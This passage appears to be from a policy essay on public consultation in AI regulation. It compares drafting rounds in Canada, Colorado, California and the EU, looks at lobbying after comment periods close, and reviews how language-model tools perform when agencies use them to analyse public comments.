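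Critics of the hearings, including Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained that witnesses had to discuss the bill without being able to read the changes the minister had promised. They also objected that people who testified early could not return once the text appeared. The committee partly avoided the problem by taking up the privacy provisions first and agreeing to wait for the AI text until it reached that subject, so most specialists on the AI part could read the amendments before they spoke. The complaint is stronger for witnesses who came in the autumn and had views on both parts of the bill. The committee could have invited them to send a supplementary letter with almost no effort.

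### Did poor consultation kill the bill?

Bill C-27 died on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including any still in committee, no matter how well the government had consulted on them.

The bill was still in committee after two and a half years. The committee began voting on it clause by clause in the spring of 2024, starting with the privacy provisions. It got stuck on those, partly over a proposed tribunal to hear appeals, and never reached the AI act. Champagne's governing Liberals had no majority, so they couldn't force the committee to move faster. From late September, a dispute over government documents also blocked most other business in the House of Commons, so the bill would have had trouble passing even if it had left committee that autumn.

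People had debated an earlier version of the privacy provisions since 2020, when the government put it in a bill that died with the 2021 election. The provisions were far more familiar than the AI act, but they failed too. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI act could have failed even with prior consultation, and the other causes look sufficient to explain the outcome.

The Canadian government probably delayed the act by not publishing a list of high-impact systems for comment before introducing it. Had it done so, it could have put the list in the original bill, and Parliament would not have waited until November 2023 to read it. Champagne wrote in his letter that "the costs of delay to Canadians would be significant", but much of the delay up to that point came from leaving the central definition out of the bill. With an earlier text and no privacy provisions attached,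 the act might have left committee before business in the House stalled, though the opposition parties might still have voted it down.

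## Does publishing several drafts keep comment meaningful?

Witnesses on Canada's AI act had to discuss a text that the minister was about to replace. A government that expects to change its draft can avoid this by promising a second draft in advance and leaving time to comment on it. Colorado's attorney general, California's privacy agency and the experts who wrote an EU code for AI companies each published more than one draft. A group that advised California's governor on the most powerful AI models published only one draft, but later explained what it had changed.

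| Process | Text open to comment | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado attorney general | Questions, no draft | June 15 to July 13, 2026 | 28 |
| | Draft rules | August 11 to September 4, 2026 | 24 |
| | Interim draft | October 6 to October 26, 2026 | 20 |
| California privacy agency | Proposed rules | November 22, 2024 to February 19, 2025 | 89 |
| | Narrowed rules | May 9 to June 2, 2025 | 24 |
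| EU code of practice | First draft | November 14 to 28, 2024 | 14 |
| | Second draft | December 19, 2024 to January 15, 2025 | 27 |
| | Third draft | March 11 to 30, 2025 | 19 |
| California frontier AI report | Draft report | March 18 to April 8, 2025 | 21 |

(Colorado accepted comments continuously from August 11 to October 26. September 4 was the cutoff for influencing the interim draft.)

### Colorado's schedule

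Colorado's new law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) requires the attorney general to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect. His office, the Department of Law, asked for comments on this law and a new chatbot law before drafting any rules (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts*, 2026). In a background paper, the department promised draft rules and at least one hearing after that (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

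Some groups held back detail because they knew a draft was coming. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest American business federation, called its July comments "intentionally directional" and reserved the right to add detail once there was a draft. EPIC (2026), writing with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, was more specific. Among other things, the three groups wanted companies to assess a system's risks before using it, a duty the legislature had just removed.

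The draft rules came out on August 11. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked anyone who wanted to influence the revised draft, promised by September 23, to comment by September 4. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips instead gave employers October 5 as the practical deadline. The official date is September 4, which also appears on the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. An employer who waited until October 5 could still comment, but too late to affect the revised draft.

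That draft was 13 days late. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber, and a graduate student's comment described in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* both date it October 6. The delay cut the time to comment on it from 33 days to 20.

### Two definitions of influence

The Colorado law covers software only if its output "materially influences" a decision about someone, meaning the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. Many people asked in the early round what this meant. The department responded in August by publishing two possible definitions and asking which it should adopt.

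Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a low score, and a manager rejects the applicant after reading the score, two pay slips and a reference from the previous landlord. Under the broad definition, the score is a minor factor only if its effect was trivial, but under the narrow one it can be minor if the pay slips and the reference played a significantly larger role.

Publishing both texts gave fair warning, because supporters of either definition could defend it. The department also asked 18 questions about software vendors and developers, mostly on duties it had not yet drafted. These gave less warning, because vendors could see that the department was considering new duties but not how it would word them.

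The department chose the narrow definition, as the Chamber had asked in September in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026). It also kept an exception that had been part of the broad definition in August. The exception helps organizations that apply a fixed cutoff, such as a college that rejects everyone below a certain grade average. The Chamber also got confirmation that people cannot demand "correction" of a score or prediction. But the interim draft still required companies to name each source of their data; the Chamber had wanted them to list only categories such as "public records".

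On timing, the Chamber had asked for either a grace period or a statement that the attorney general would use his discretion in enforcing the rules at first. The department provided the statement in a cover letter, saying that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber then replied that such a statement does not bind anyone, and asked for duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber is right that the statement is not binding, but the exchange also shows how another round of comment allows a well-staffed group to accept one concession and ask for a bigger one.

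EPIC and its partners called the ADMT rules a positive step in October but warned that companies could use several provisions to evade responsibility. That worry is plausible because the definition is narrow. A company can avoid the law's duties by showing that a qualified employee with decision-making authority independently reviewed other substantial information, and most of the evidence will be the company's own records. The Chamber has nearly the opposite complaint. The interim draft presumes the software influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw the output and the decision matched it, so a manager who independently reaches the same conclusion has to prove that it was independent.

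Criticism from both sides does not show that the department found the right compromise. More of the changes favored the Chamber, partly because it asked for edits to particular rules. EPIC's request for risk assessments was much harder to grant because the legislature had decided against them.

Colorado does not appear to have published final rules by early December. A November 20 comparison, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), sets California's finalized rules beside Colorado's statute. The text of Colorado's rules could still change without another chance to comment. The Colorado Department of Law warned in its notice that it might modify the rules after the hearing, and its *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* mentioned possible "significant changes" and additional rules. These warnings are too general for readers to know which clauses to watch.

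The extra draft also took time that companies wanted for preparing. The hearing was held only 67 days before the law and rules take effect. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents consumer lenders, had complained in September that its members needed considerably more time. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, business groups were still asking for more time on the day of the hearing. The department could have eased this conflict by skipping the early round and publishing its first draft in June, but that draft would have lacked the alternatives that made the August round useful.

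### California's shrinking rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent longer on its ADMT rules. It began discussing drafts in public in November 2023, a year before it formally proposed the rules. It extended the comment deadline because of the Los Angeles wildfires and received more than 600 comments on the proposal. In May 2025 it published a much narrower version for comment, using the state's shorter procedure for foreseeable changes. The board adopted the rules in July.

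The definition of ADMT changed the most. The 2023 draft covered software that helped a person make a decision. The formal proposal narrowed this to software used to "substantially facilitate" the decision, for example by producing a score that a recruiter used as a key factor. The May 2025 version covered only software that replaced or substantially replaced human decision-making. Under the final rules, Zweifel-Keegan explains, a company avoids this definition if a person understands the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a recruiter does all this with a résumé score, the rules don't cover the software, even if the score was the main reason for a rejection.

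The agency also removed other subjects before the board adopted the ADMT rules. The proposal would have given people rights over some uses of ADMT for targeted advertising, monitoring workers and students, and tracking people in public places. It would also have covered decisions about insurance and criminal justice. The agency's staff estimated that the May changes would cut the first-year cost of the ADMT rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

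People disagree about why the agency retreated. Its staff said the changes were mainly meant to simplify compliance and reduce costs. Labor and privacy groups blamed pressure from the technology industry and its allies in government. Governor Newsom had written to the agency in April 2025 to warn of unintended consequences and substantial costs, and a group of legislators had argued that the agency was exceeding its powers.

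Newsom's letter cannot have prompted the board to start narrowing the rules, because the board had told staff to do so at a meeting on April 4, nearly three weeks earlier. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, had voted against the proposal in November 2024 because he thought it was too broad. But the board may well have known the governor's views before he wrote the letter, and many of the comments it had received came from companies that wanted the same cuts. The published reasons describe the benefits of each change, but they can't show how much each source of pressure influenced the board.

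The round in May and June had little effect on the text, which the board adopted almost unchanged. The agency had reasons to stop there, because another substantial change would have required another comment period, and a proposed rule in California lapses if the agency does not complete it within a year of the notice. Unions did not get the protections for monitored workers back, but the extra round let them object in public before the board dropped those protections, and the agency had to answer their objections in its final statement of reasons.

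### Three drafts of the EU code

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission's AI Office. The office had received about 430 submissions to an initial consultation, and nearly a thousand people took part in the opening plenary on September 30, 2024. Participants included researchers, AI companies, copyright holders and civil society groups.

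The experts deliberately left the first draft incomplete and included questions about what to add. This gave participants a real opportunity to influence the code, but they had only two weeks to respond. They had almost four weeks for the second draft, over Christmas and New Year, and less than three for the third.

Unlike California's ADMT rules, the code kept changing in substance from draft to draft. The early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that makers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and civil rights groups objected. The final code did not restore discrimination to the main list, but it partly met their objection by requiring companies to follow a process for identifying other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

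Copyright holders did worse, because the final code dropped a duty that the third draft had included. That duty would have required companies that trained models on data collected by someone else to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector had respected websites' instructions to keep automated programs out. The final code also folded a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers into a broader measure on a company's "risk culture". The number of safety commitments fell from 16 to 10, but this overstates the cuts because the experts combined several commitments.

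These last changes appeared in the final code on July 10, 2025, more than three months after comments on the third draft closed. There was no fourth draft for public comment. The code was already over two months late, and the duties it explained were due to apply on August 2. Another two-week round in June would have been possible but tight. Because the earlier drafts were public, outsiders could at least compare them with the final text and see what had been removed. The experts described their main changes but did not answer comments one by one, so a publisher could see that the duty on outside data had disappeared, but not who had objected to it.

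The plenary was too large for much discussion. The experts divided the work among four groups, but if 250 people attended a two-hour meeting of one group, each would still have only about 29 seconds to speak. Participants could submit written comments and questions, but the companies that make the models also had separate workshops with the experts. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access.

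There was a reasonable case for meeting the companies separately, since they knew how their models worked and a voluntary code would have achieved little if none of them signed. But the need for their signatures also gave them bargaining power that other participants lacked, however many drafts the experts published. The Commission could have reduced the imbalance by publishing detailed notes of the workshops before each comment deadline, so that other participants knew which company arguments they needed to answer.

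### A single draft with an explanation

After vetoing Senate Bill 1047, Newsom convened an expert group. The group published a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions, and issued the final report on June 17.

The group explained in the final report how it had revised the draft in response to feedback. It kept its main recommendations, such as more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. It also added evidence that had appeared since March, some of it from AI companies' own tests, and concluded that the case for concern about AI's role in weapons development had strengthened.

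Nobody outside the group could comment on the new evidence before the report came out. This seems acceptable, since the report imposed no duties and the legislature still had to debate any bill based on it. The account of changes was more useful than a second round of comment would have been, because readers could see how the experts had used the comments, and the report was ready before Wiener expanded his bill in July.

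### Who keeps commenting?

Each additional draft takes an agency some weeks and requires every participant to read and respond again. People may stop commenting even though the text still matters to them, a problem known as participant fatigue. If mostly large organizations remain, the later rounds could make the record less representative than a single round would have.

The Chamber sent Colorado three sets of comments in under four months. SIFMA (2026), the trade association for brokers and investment banks, wrote in both July and September, and EPIC and its partners wrote in July and October. All of these groups have staff whose job is to do this work. A small landlord who uses tenant-scoring software would have had to compare the August and October drafts without such help. Even finding the same rule in both drafts took some care, because rules such as the one on human review had moved,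 in that case from 7.7 to 8.7.

This suggests that repeated rounds favor organizations with staff, but it is not good evidence of fatigue. The landlord might not have commented even if there had been only one draft. Kerry Thornhill, the graduate student whose comment confirms the October date, responded to the interim draft, asking that rejected applicants receive specific reasons they could challenge. Later rounds can attract people as well as exhaust them, particularly when a clearer text shows them what they could gain or lose.

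A fall in the number of comments would also be hard to interpret. A person who stops writing may be tired, satisfied with the new draft, or convinced that nobody is listening. In California, the May round invited comments only on what had changed, so fewer people had a reason to respond. To measure fatigue properly, a researcher would have to follow the same commenters through all the rounds and ask those who stopped why.

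The clearest cases of groups leaving the EU process were protests. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left in March 2025 because the third draft did not address AI's threat to reliable information. A coalition of copyright holders stayed involved but said it would prefer no code to that draft. Both had followed the process closely enough to object to specific omissions, so shorter documents or longer deadlines would probably not have satisfied them.

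Publishing several drafts gives fair warning mainly to people who keep following the rule after the first draft. Colorado sent updates to a mailing list and posted them on its website. If the labeling agency had done the same, the audiobook platform's lawyer would have had no reason to join the list. When a new draft extends the rule to another industry, the agency has to contact that industry directly.

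### Do more drafts make rules weaker?

California's definition of ADMT became narrower at each major step, and Colorado chose the narrower of its two definitions. The final EU code was also less demanding for companies on some subjects than earlier drafts had been. A supporter of strong rules could reasonably conclude that every extra round gives industry another chance to weaken them.

Publishing several drafts could produce this pattern because companies can see exactly what a specific duty would cost them and use each draft to decide what to oppose next. The people who would benefit from the duty are often harder to organize. If drafters put more in the first draft than they expect to keep, so that they have room to bargain, critics will treat every concession as a loss.

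But these cases don't show that publishing several drafts caused the weakening. Colorado's legislature and New York's governor both removed major duties from AI legislation without a formal comment round, so industry influence evidently doesn't depend on repeated consultation. Public drafts also let civil rights groups spot the change on discrimination in the EU code and reverse part of it.

Some of the cuts may also have improved the rules. California's 2023 definition could have covered a spreadsheet that a manager used to compare job applicants, which would have required paperwork for many small decisions with little benefit. The final definition covers too little, because a company can still rely heavily on a score without being covered if an employee reviews it properly. Counting the obligations removed between drafts doesn't show which removals were useful corrections and which were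 concessions, so anyone judging the process has to ask what protection each deleted clause would have provided.

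## Who shapes the text after the comment period closes?

The AI companies that held separate workshops with the drafters of the EU code could raise objections that other participants never heard. People can influence many rules in similar ways after a formal comment period ends. Officials still hold meetings, legislators still write to them, the US president's staff review the text, and drafts leak.

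Suppose the labeling agency adds its audio clause in month nine and sends the new draft to other ministries. A lobbyist for a large music service gets a copy, meets with the agency, and says that a spoken label would spoil every song. The agency exempts music. The audiobook platform would have a similar objection, but its lawyer still thinks the rule covers only video. Neither company could comment on the audio clause in spring because it hadn't been written yet, and only the music service got to comment on it in winter.

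### Two American rulings on private contacts

In 1975 the Federal Communications Commission restricted the films and sports that cable companies could sell to subscribers, because it feared the companies would outbid free television. The D.C. Circuit's *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) describes the lobbying that followed the final oral argument in October 1974. According to one participant, word of the commission's tentative decisions leaked after each closed meeting, and lobbyists rushed in to press for changes. Before the commission adopted the rules in March 1975, broadcasters met its members or staff about 18 times, cable companies nine times, and film and sports interests five times each, while the public interest groups in the case had no meetings.

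Broadcasters had used one of these meetings to describe the kind of regulation they "could live with". The judges wrote that if the broadcasters had been less candid in their public comments, and the commission had relied on what they said in private, the public discussion was a sham. The judges held that once an agency has proposed a rule, the officials working on it should refuse to discuss it with interested private parties. If a conversation happens anyway, the agency must immediately put a summary in the public file so that others can respond.

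Judge MacKinnon agreed with the result but thought the principle too broad. He wanted to limit it to rules that settle competing private claims to something valuable, and the court soon moved closer to his view. The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981) concerns limits on sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The EPA closed its comment period in January 1979 and then received almost 300 more written submissions. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) said that most of them arrived after the leak of a draft that set a strict limit of 0.55 pounds per million BTU of heat. EDF blamed the higher final limit of 1.2 pounds on an "ex parte blitz" by the coal industry, meaning private contacts without the other side present. It objected to nine meetings, including two that coal industry officials attended with Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, from the coal state of West Virginia.

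The court upheld the EPA's procedure. The Clean Air Act did not forbid these conversations, and the judges thought unelected officials should remain accessible to the people they regulate. EDF had also been able to respond to the most important new evidence. The EPA had invited EDF to the meeting where the coal association presented new data, and EDF sent a detailed rebuttal two weeks later.

| | *Home Box Office* (1977) | *Sierra Club* (1981) |
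|---|---|---|
| Private talks after comment closes | Officials should refuse them | Allowed |
| Late documents | Must go in the public file | Must go in if they are of "central relevance" |
| Talks that take place anyway | Agency must file a summary | Agency must file a summary if they are of central relevance, which it judges itself |
| Talks with the president | Not at issue | Usually need no record |

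The main safeguard in *Sierra Club* is that the EPA may not base a rule on information missing from the public file. This requirement comes from the Clean Air Act, and section 553 has no equivalent. It helps judges check the agency's reasons, but the public learns little from it about who asked for a change. The EPA's note on one of the Byrd meetings was 49 words long. The judges acknowledged that private pressure from a president could produce a rule that the evidence supports but that the agency would not otherwise have chosen, and that courts could not police this.

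### Lobbying at the White House

The president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews most agencies' significant rules before they become final. By then the draft contains the agency's answers to the public comments. Outsiders can still ask OMB for a meeting, and since 1993 an executive order has required OMB to log those meetings publicly and disclose any documents it receives.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. Interest groups lobbied OMB on only 126 of them. For 119 of these, the researchers used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency sent to OMB with the published rule. The texts differed by 18 percent on average, though half differed by 11 percent or less.

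Rules that drew more lobbying tended to change more. Each additional interest group was associated with an extra 0.6 percentage points of changed text, five additional lobbying firms with about 10 points, and each additional meeting attended only by industry with 2.3 points. Drug companies, for example, lobbied on a rule about inhalers that use ozone-depleting gases. One group asked for more time for a common asthma drug, and the final rule allowed another year. No public interest group lobbied on that rule, though patients may well have wanted the delay too.

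Haeder and Yackee's figures don't really support their conclusion that public interest groups do not seem to have the same influence as industry. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was about 5 points, higher than industry's, but the margin of error was more than 6. There were probably too few of these meetings to tell.

The study is also limited because it compares heavily lobbied rules with lightly lobbied ones, so it doesn't show how much lobbying changes a rule compared with no lobbying. It measures how much text changed, not whether the rule became stricter or looser. Controversy over a rule may also lead to both lobbying and rewriting, even if the lobbying has no effect. The researchers controlled for a rule's length, its economic significance and earlier OMB reviews, but they acknowledge that the association may not be causal.

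The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65 percent of participants in meetings with OMB about rules under review represented regulated industries and 12 percent represented public interest groups. The center advocates stronger regulation, but its figures come from OMB's own records. OMB generally meets with anyone who asks, so the imbalance seems to come from differences in who knows that a rule is under review and can afford to send someone.

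### Before the proposal and after the final rule

Banning contacts after the comment period would not remove the imbalance between industry and public interest groups, because much of the bargaining happens earlier. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined the EPA's files on 90 rules for toxic air pollution. Before each proposal, the EPA recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. During the comment period, industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule and public interest groups sent 2.4. Industry outnumbered public interest groups by about 15 to one in the comments, compared with about 120 to one in the earlier informal contacts.

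The logical outgrowth test probably encourages agencies that want to avoid a second round of comment to settle the text with the companies that might sue before publishing anything. *Home Box Office* added to the incentive by generally letting agencies keep those conversations out of the public file.

Bargaining can also continue after a rule is final. The EPA later revised 63 of the 90 rules, about five times each on average, and fewer than two of those five revisions went through notice and comment. Some revisions only corrected technical details. But Wagner and colleagues describe an earlier study of a rule on wood preservatives, which drew comments from 267 individuals and groups. Only three groups took part in the lawsuit that followed. Greenpeace and EDF had won concessions during the rulemaking but stayed out of the lawsuit, which undercut some of those concessions.

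These 90 rules are an extreme case. The EPA had to base its limits on the best equipment already in use, so it needed to ask companies what they used. It also issued 66 of them under court-ordered deadlines, which the researchers believe environmental groups had sued to obtain. Those groups got rules sooner, but the hurry may have made officials more dependent on industry for information. Regulators of advanced AI models are in a similar position because developers know the most about how the models work and officials often have little time.

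### The fourth column

In the EU, the most important late drafting happens in trilogues, where negotiators work from a four-column table. Three columns contain the institutions' public opening positions, and the fourth contains proposed compromises. By the time of the 2018 ruling described below, 70 to 80 percent of EU laws went through trilogues, and legislators usually adopted the agreed compromises with little change.

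Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked for the tables on several laws under negotiation, and Parliament withheld the fourth column of some of them. Parliament argued before the General Court of the European Union, in *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), that the column held only provisional wording and that early disclosure would make institutions answer for text that might not reflect their position. The Council said negotiators needed a "climate of trust" to make concessions to one another. The Council and the Commission also wanted to limit interference by third parties.

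The court ruled for De Capitani, finding that the tables are part of the legislative process and rejecting a general presumption of secrecy. The court's press release, *The European Parliament must in principle grant access, on specific request* (2018), states the new rule in its title. An institution can still refuse, but it must show that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making in that particular case.

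The words "on specific request" greatly weaken this right, because a reply can take longer than the negotiations. LobbyControl's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman* (2023) describes the group's February 2022 request for the table on the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. Parliament extended its deadline several times and released the full documents only after the talks had ended. The European Ombudsman (2023) found maladministration. O'Reilly (2023), then the Ombudsman, later examined how all three institutions handled such requests.

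Going to court takes even longer. In July 2023 the Council refused to release documents on two migration bills, according to the judgment published by Lexploria, a legal database. Legislators adopted the bills in May 2024, but the court did not rule on the refusal until October 2025. The ruling can help future applicants, but it came too late for anyone to use it to comment on the bills.

Meanwhile, the tables leak to the specialist press. During the 2026 talks on the AI omnibus, the news service Agence Europe obtained one dated April 15. Its article *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus* reported the points already settled to subscribers three weeks before the final deal. A company that subscribes to such services, or knows someone in the negotiations, could respond in time. A small developer worried about the nudification ban would have had to know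 that the table existed, request it, and hope for a quick answer.

### The last weeks of the AI Act

The AI Act talks in late 2023 show how much can happen between two closed meetings. On October 24, negotiators made progress on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*. They planned to meet again on December 6. In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models and proposing codes of conduct instead. The developers Mistral AI, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had been arguing against strict rules, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral.

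Official meeting lists give some idea of who had access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that later criticized the workshops on the EU code, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to November. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The lists did not cover the more junior officials who do much of the drafting, or record what anyone asked for or obtained.

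The final law kept binding duties for the makers of these models, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. But they and their governments could argue about the rules while there was still time to change them. In July, Vranken, on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory, had asked Parliament for the latest negotiating table (*Trilogue AI Act*, 2023). Parliament promised to handle the request within 15 working days. Even a prompt answer would have shown only the July text, so he would have had to ask again in the autumn to see what the negotiators were discussing by then.

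### Are late contacts worth keeping?

The best defense of late contacts is that they fix mistakes quickly. A company can tell an official in ten minutes that a clause is technically impossible, while a second round of comment takes weeks. Officials who refused all these calls would adopt more rules that don't work. The lopsided meeting counts are also weaker evidence of favoritism than they seem, because officials who need to know how a product works will talk mostly to the people who make it.

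This defense justifies sharing facts much better than it justifies bargaining. The music service was useful when it explained what a spoken label does to a song, and the agency could have published that explanation the same day. A broadcaster that says in private what it "could live with" is negotiating, and its opponents have no chance to make a counteroffer. The defense also assumes that someone will call about each mistake. When industry makes 84 contacts and public interest groups make fewer than one, officials are likely to hear about most errors that are expensive for companies and few that harm anyone else.

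Candor is a reasonable concern when negotiators talk to one another, but it doesn't justify secrecy about what lobbyists tell them. A government that might give up one demand to win another may not say so if its voters will read about it the next morning. The argument for secrecy is much weaker once a draft has leaked, because organized interests probably have the text by then and withholding it mainly keeps it from people without connections.

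A late change harms outsiders more when insiders can still respond to it. If nobody could contact the labeling agency after the comment period, the audio clause would surprise the music service and the audiobook platform equally, and both would have a reason to demand that the agency reopen comment. If the music service has private access, it gets its exemption and loses interest in reopening comment. The audiobook platform is left with a worse rule than its competitor for listeners' time, and without a powerful ally who might have helped change it.

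## Can AI tools make a second round fast enough?

The music service got its exemption because it saw the new draft in time. A second round of comment would give the audiobook platform the same chance, but the labeling agency adds its audio clause in month nine of twelve and may think it cannot spare the weeks. Language models can do some of the work of a second round in hours.

| Step | What software can shorten | What still takes people's time |
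|---|---|---|
| Finding the changes | Comparing the two drafts | Checking which changes matter |
| Telling those affected | Listing the industries a new clause covers | Reaching them and getting their attention |
| Receiving comments | Explaining the clause, drafting a letter | Working out costs, consulting colleagues or members |
| Sorting comments | Grouping duplicates, tagging topics | Reading the unusual ones |
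| Answering comments | Writing first drafts of replies | Deciding whether to change the rule |

The wait for comments is the hardest part to shorten. With a chatbot's help, the platform's lawyer could understand the audio clause in a few minutes, but would still have to ask colleagues how many titles use synthetic voices and what labeling them would cost. If the agency allows thirty days for this, software can save time only before and after those thirty days.

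### Finding what changed

Any word processor can mark the differences between two drafts, but picking out the ones that matter is harder. Fan and Yao tested their own software on environmental rules. They separately judged whether the differences between 150 pairs of proposed and final obligations would require a company to act differently, and disagreed on only six. The software, which scored how similar the two texts were, caught only about half of the changes they considered substantive. Cutting a deadline from eighteen months to three, for example, changes one word and leaves the sentence almost identical.

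Language models should do better because they can take account of what the words mean. In the same study, a model that matched comments to obligations agreed with human readers at 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The similarity software scored 0.14 at telling editorial changes from substantive ones. These are different tasks, and Fan and Yao leave testing a language model on the second for later work. Tools such as FRTracker may also help readers. Leahey (2026) uses it in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* to break federal rules into separate duties, so someone could look through a list of new duties instead of rereading the whole rule.

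Such a list helps only people who are already tracking the rule. A model could probably tell the agency that the audio clause covers audiobook publishers, but an official would have to write to them.

### How agencies use language models on comments

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Sorting comments used to be slow manual work. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors photocopied comments, cut them up and grouped the pieces by category.

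The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes several newer tools in its public inventory. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a tool to detect each commenter's stance because manual review takes so much time and effort. The entry gives no error rate and lists documentation on the suitability of the evaluation data as missing. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling* says staff still read every comment after another CDC tool groups them by topic. The department's agency for children and families used a language model to tag comments and draft summaries, but HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* lists that use as retired.

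In August, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that the CDC was using generative AI to judge whether commenters supported a proposed rule, opposed it or were neutral. The Department of Transportation was using AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The department's *AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* says this kind of analysis will reduce delays in regulatory decisions.

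The labeling agency needs to know why the audiobook platform objects. A count of supporters and opponents would not help it much, because one letter that gives a good reason can matter more than a thousand that give none.

### What the British tests found

The UK government has published accuracy tests of a similar tool, Consult, which generates a list of themes from all the responses to a question and then uses a language model to assign themes to each response. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers checked the assigned themes and made no changes for 60 percent of the responses. The median check took 23 seconds. Consult scored 0.76 on a measure that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned themes, where 1 is perfect. This is fairly close to human performance,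 since two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other in an earlier test.

These results probably make Consult look somewhat better than it is, because the team that built it ran the test and the reviewers saw the tool's answers before giving their own. Staff also found it slow and tiring to approve the list of themes, a step that a quick second round could not skip.

Consult's more serious weakness is in spotting unexpected points. Reviewers marked 793 responses as containing something outside the list of themes, while Consult marked only 47. Reviewers made some of those marks by mistake or to record general disapproval, and many of the missing themes had appeared on a longer list that Consult produced earlier. Makinson and colleagues found it reassuring that the errors hardly affected which themes ranked highest. But a second round on a late change is largely meant to find objections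 that nobody anticipated, and only one or two people may raise them.

Summaries have a similar problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compares 18 models on 3,000 written opinions and reports that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) cites an earlier test on comments to a US telecommunications agency, in which models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Summarizing in stages may help. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), it made models less likely to omit speakers because of where they spoke in a debate, although differences between parties remained.

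An agency that relies on such a summary may overlook a comment it must legally answer. Drafting the replies with AI adds another risk, because a court will ask how the agency got from the evidence to its decision. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor group, told the panel covered by Government Executive that officials may be unable to explain how an advanced model reached its result. Another speaker feared that officials could use AI to discard comments they disliked. He pointed out that in 2025 government staff had asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programs. The public learned of that case, which concerned grants rather than comments, only through a lawsuit.

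### Can a model stand in for the public?

An agency in a hurry might ask a model what people would say instead of asking them. Spangher and colleagues built a test, DOCKETBench, that shows how well this might work. They took 558 rulemakings from their collection of federal rules and asked five models (OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5, and two versions of Meta's Llama) how each proposal should change. Software split the models' answers into separate claims, and gpt-4o-mini compared these with the claims real commenters had made about the same rules.

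Only 18 to 30 percent of a model's claims, depending on the model, matched a point that a real commenter had made. The models covered 27 to 40 percent of the points that real commenters had raised. When the researchers told the models to write as seven kinds of commenter, such as a labor union or a company, coverage rose to as much as 60 percent, but mostly because the models made far more claims. The share of claims that matched a real one barely changed.

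A model's claim can be useful even if it matches no real comment. More than half of the models' claims addressed a topic people had discussed but made a different point, and the test does not measure whether those points were good. An agency could reasonably use a model to check a draft for contradictions before publishing it.

The researchers also counted how often a model and a real commenter took the same side when both addressed the same point. Four of the five models agreed most with commenters from government, and four agreed least with labor unions. gpt-4o-mini agreed with government commenters 68 percent of the time and with unions 38 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller for gpt-5, which agreed most with industry, at 68 percent, and least with unions, at 61 percent. Unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, so the models' leanings explain only part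 of the low agreement with unions.

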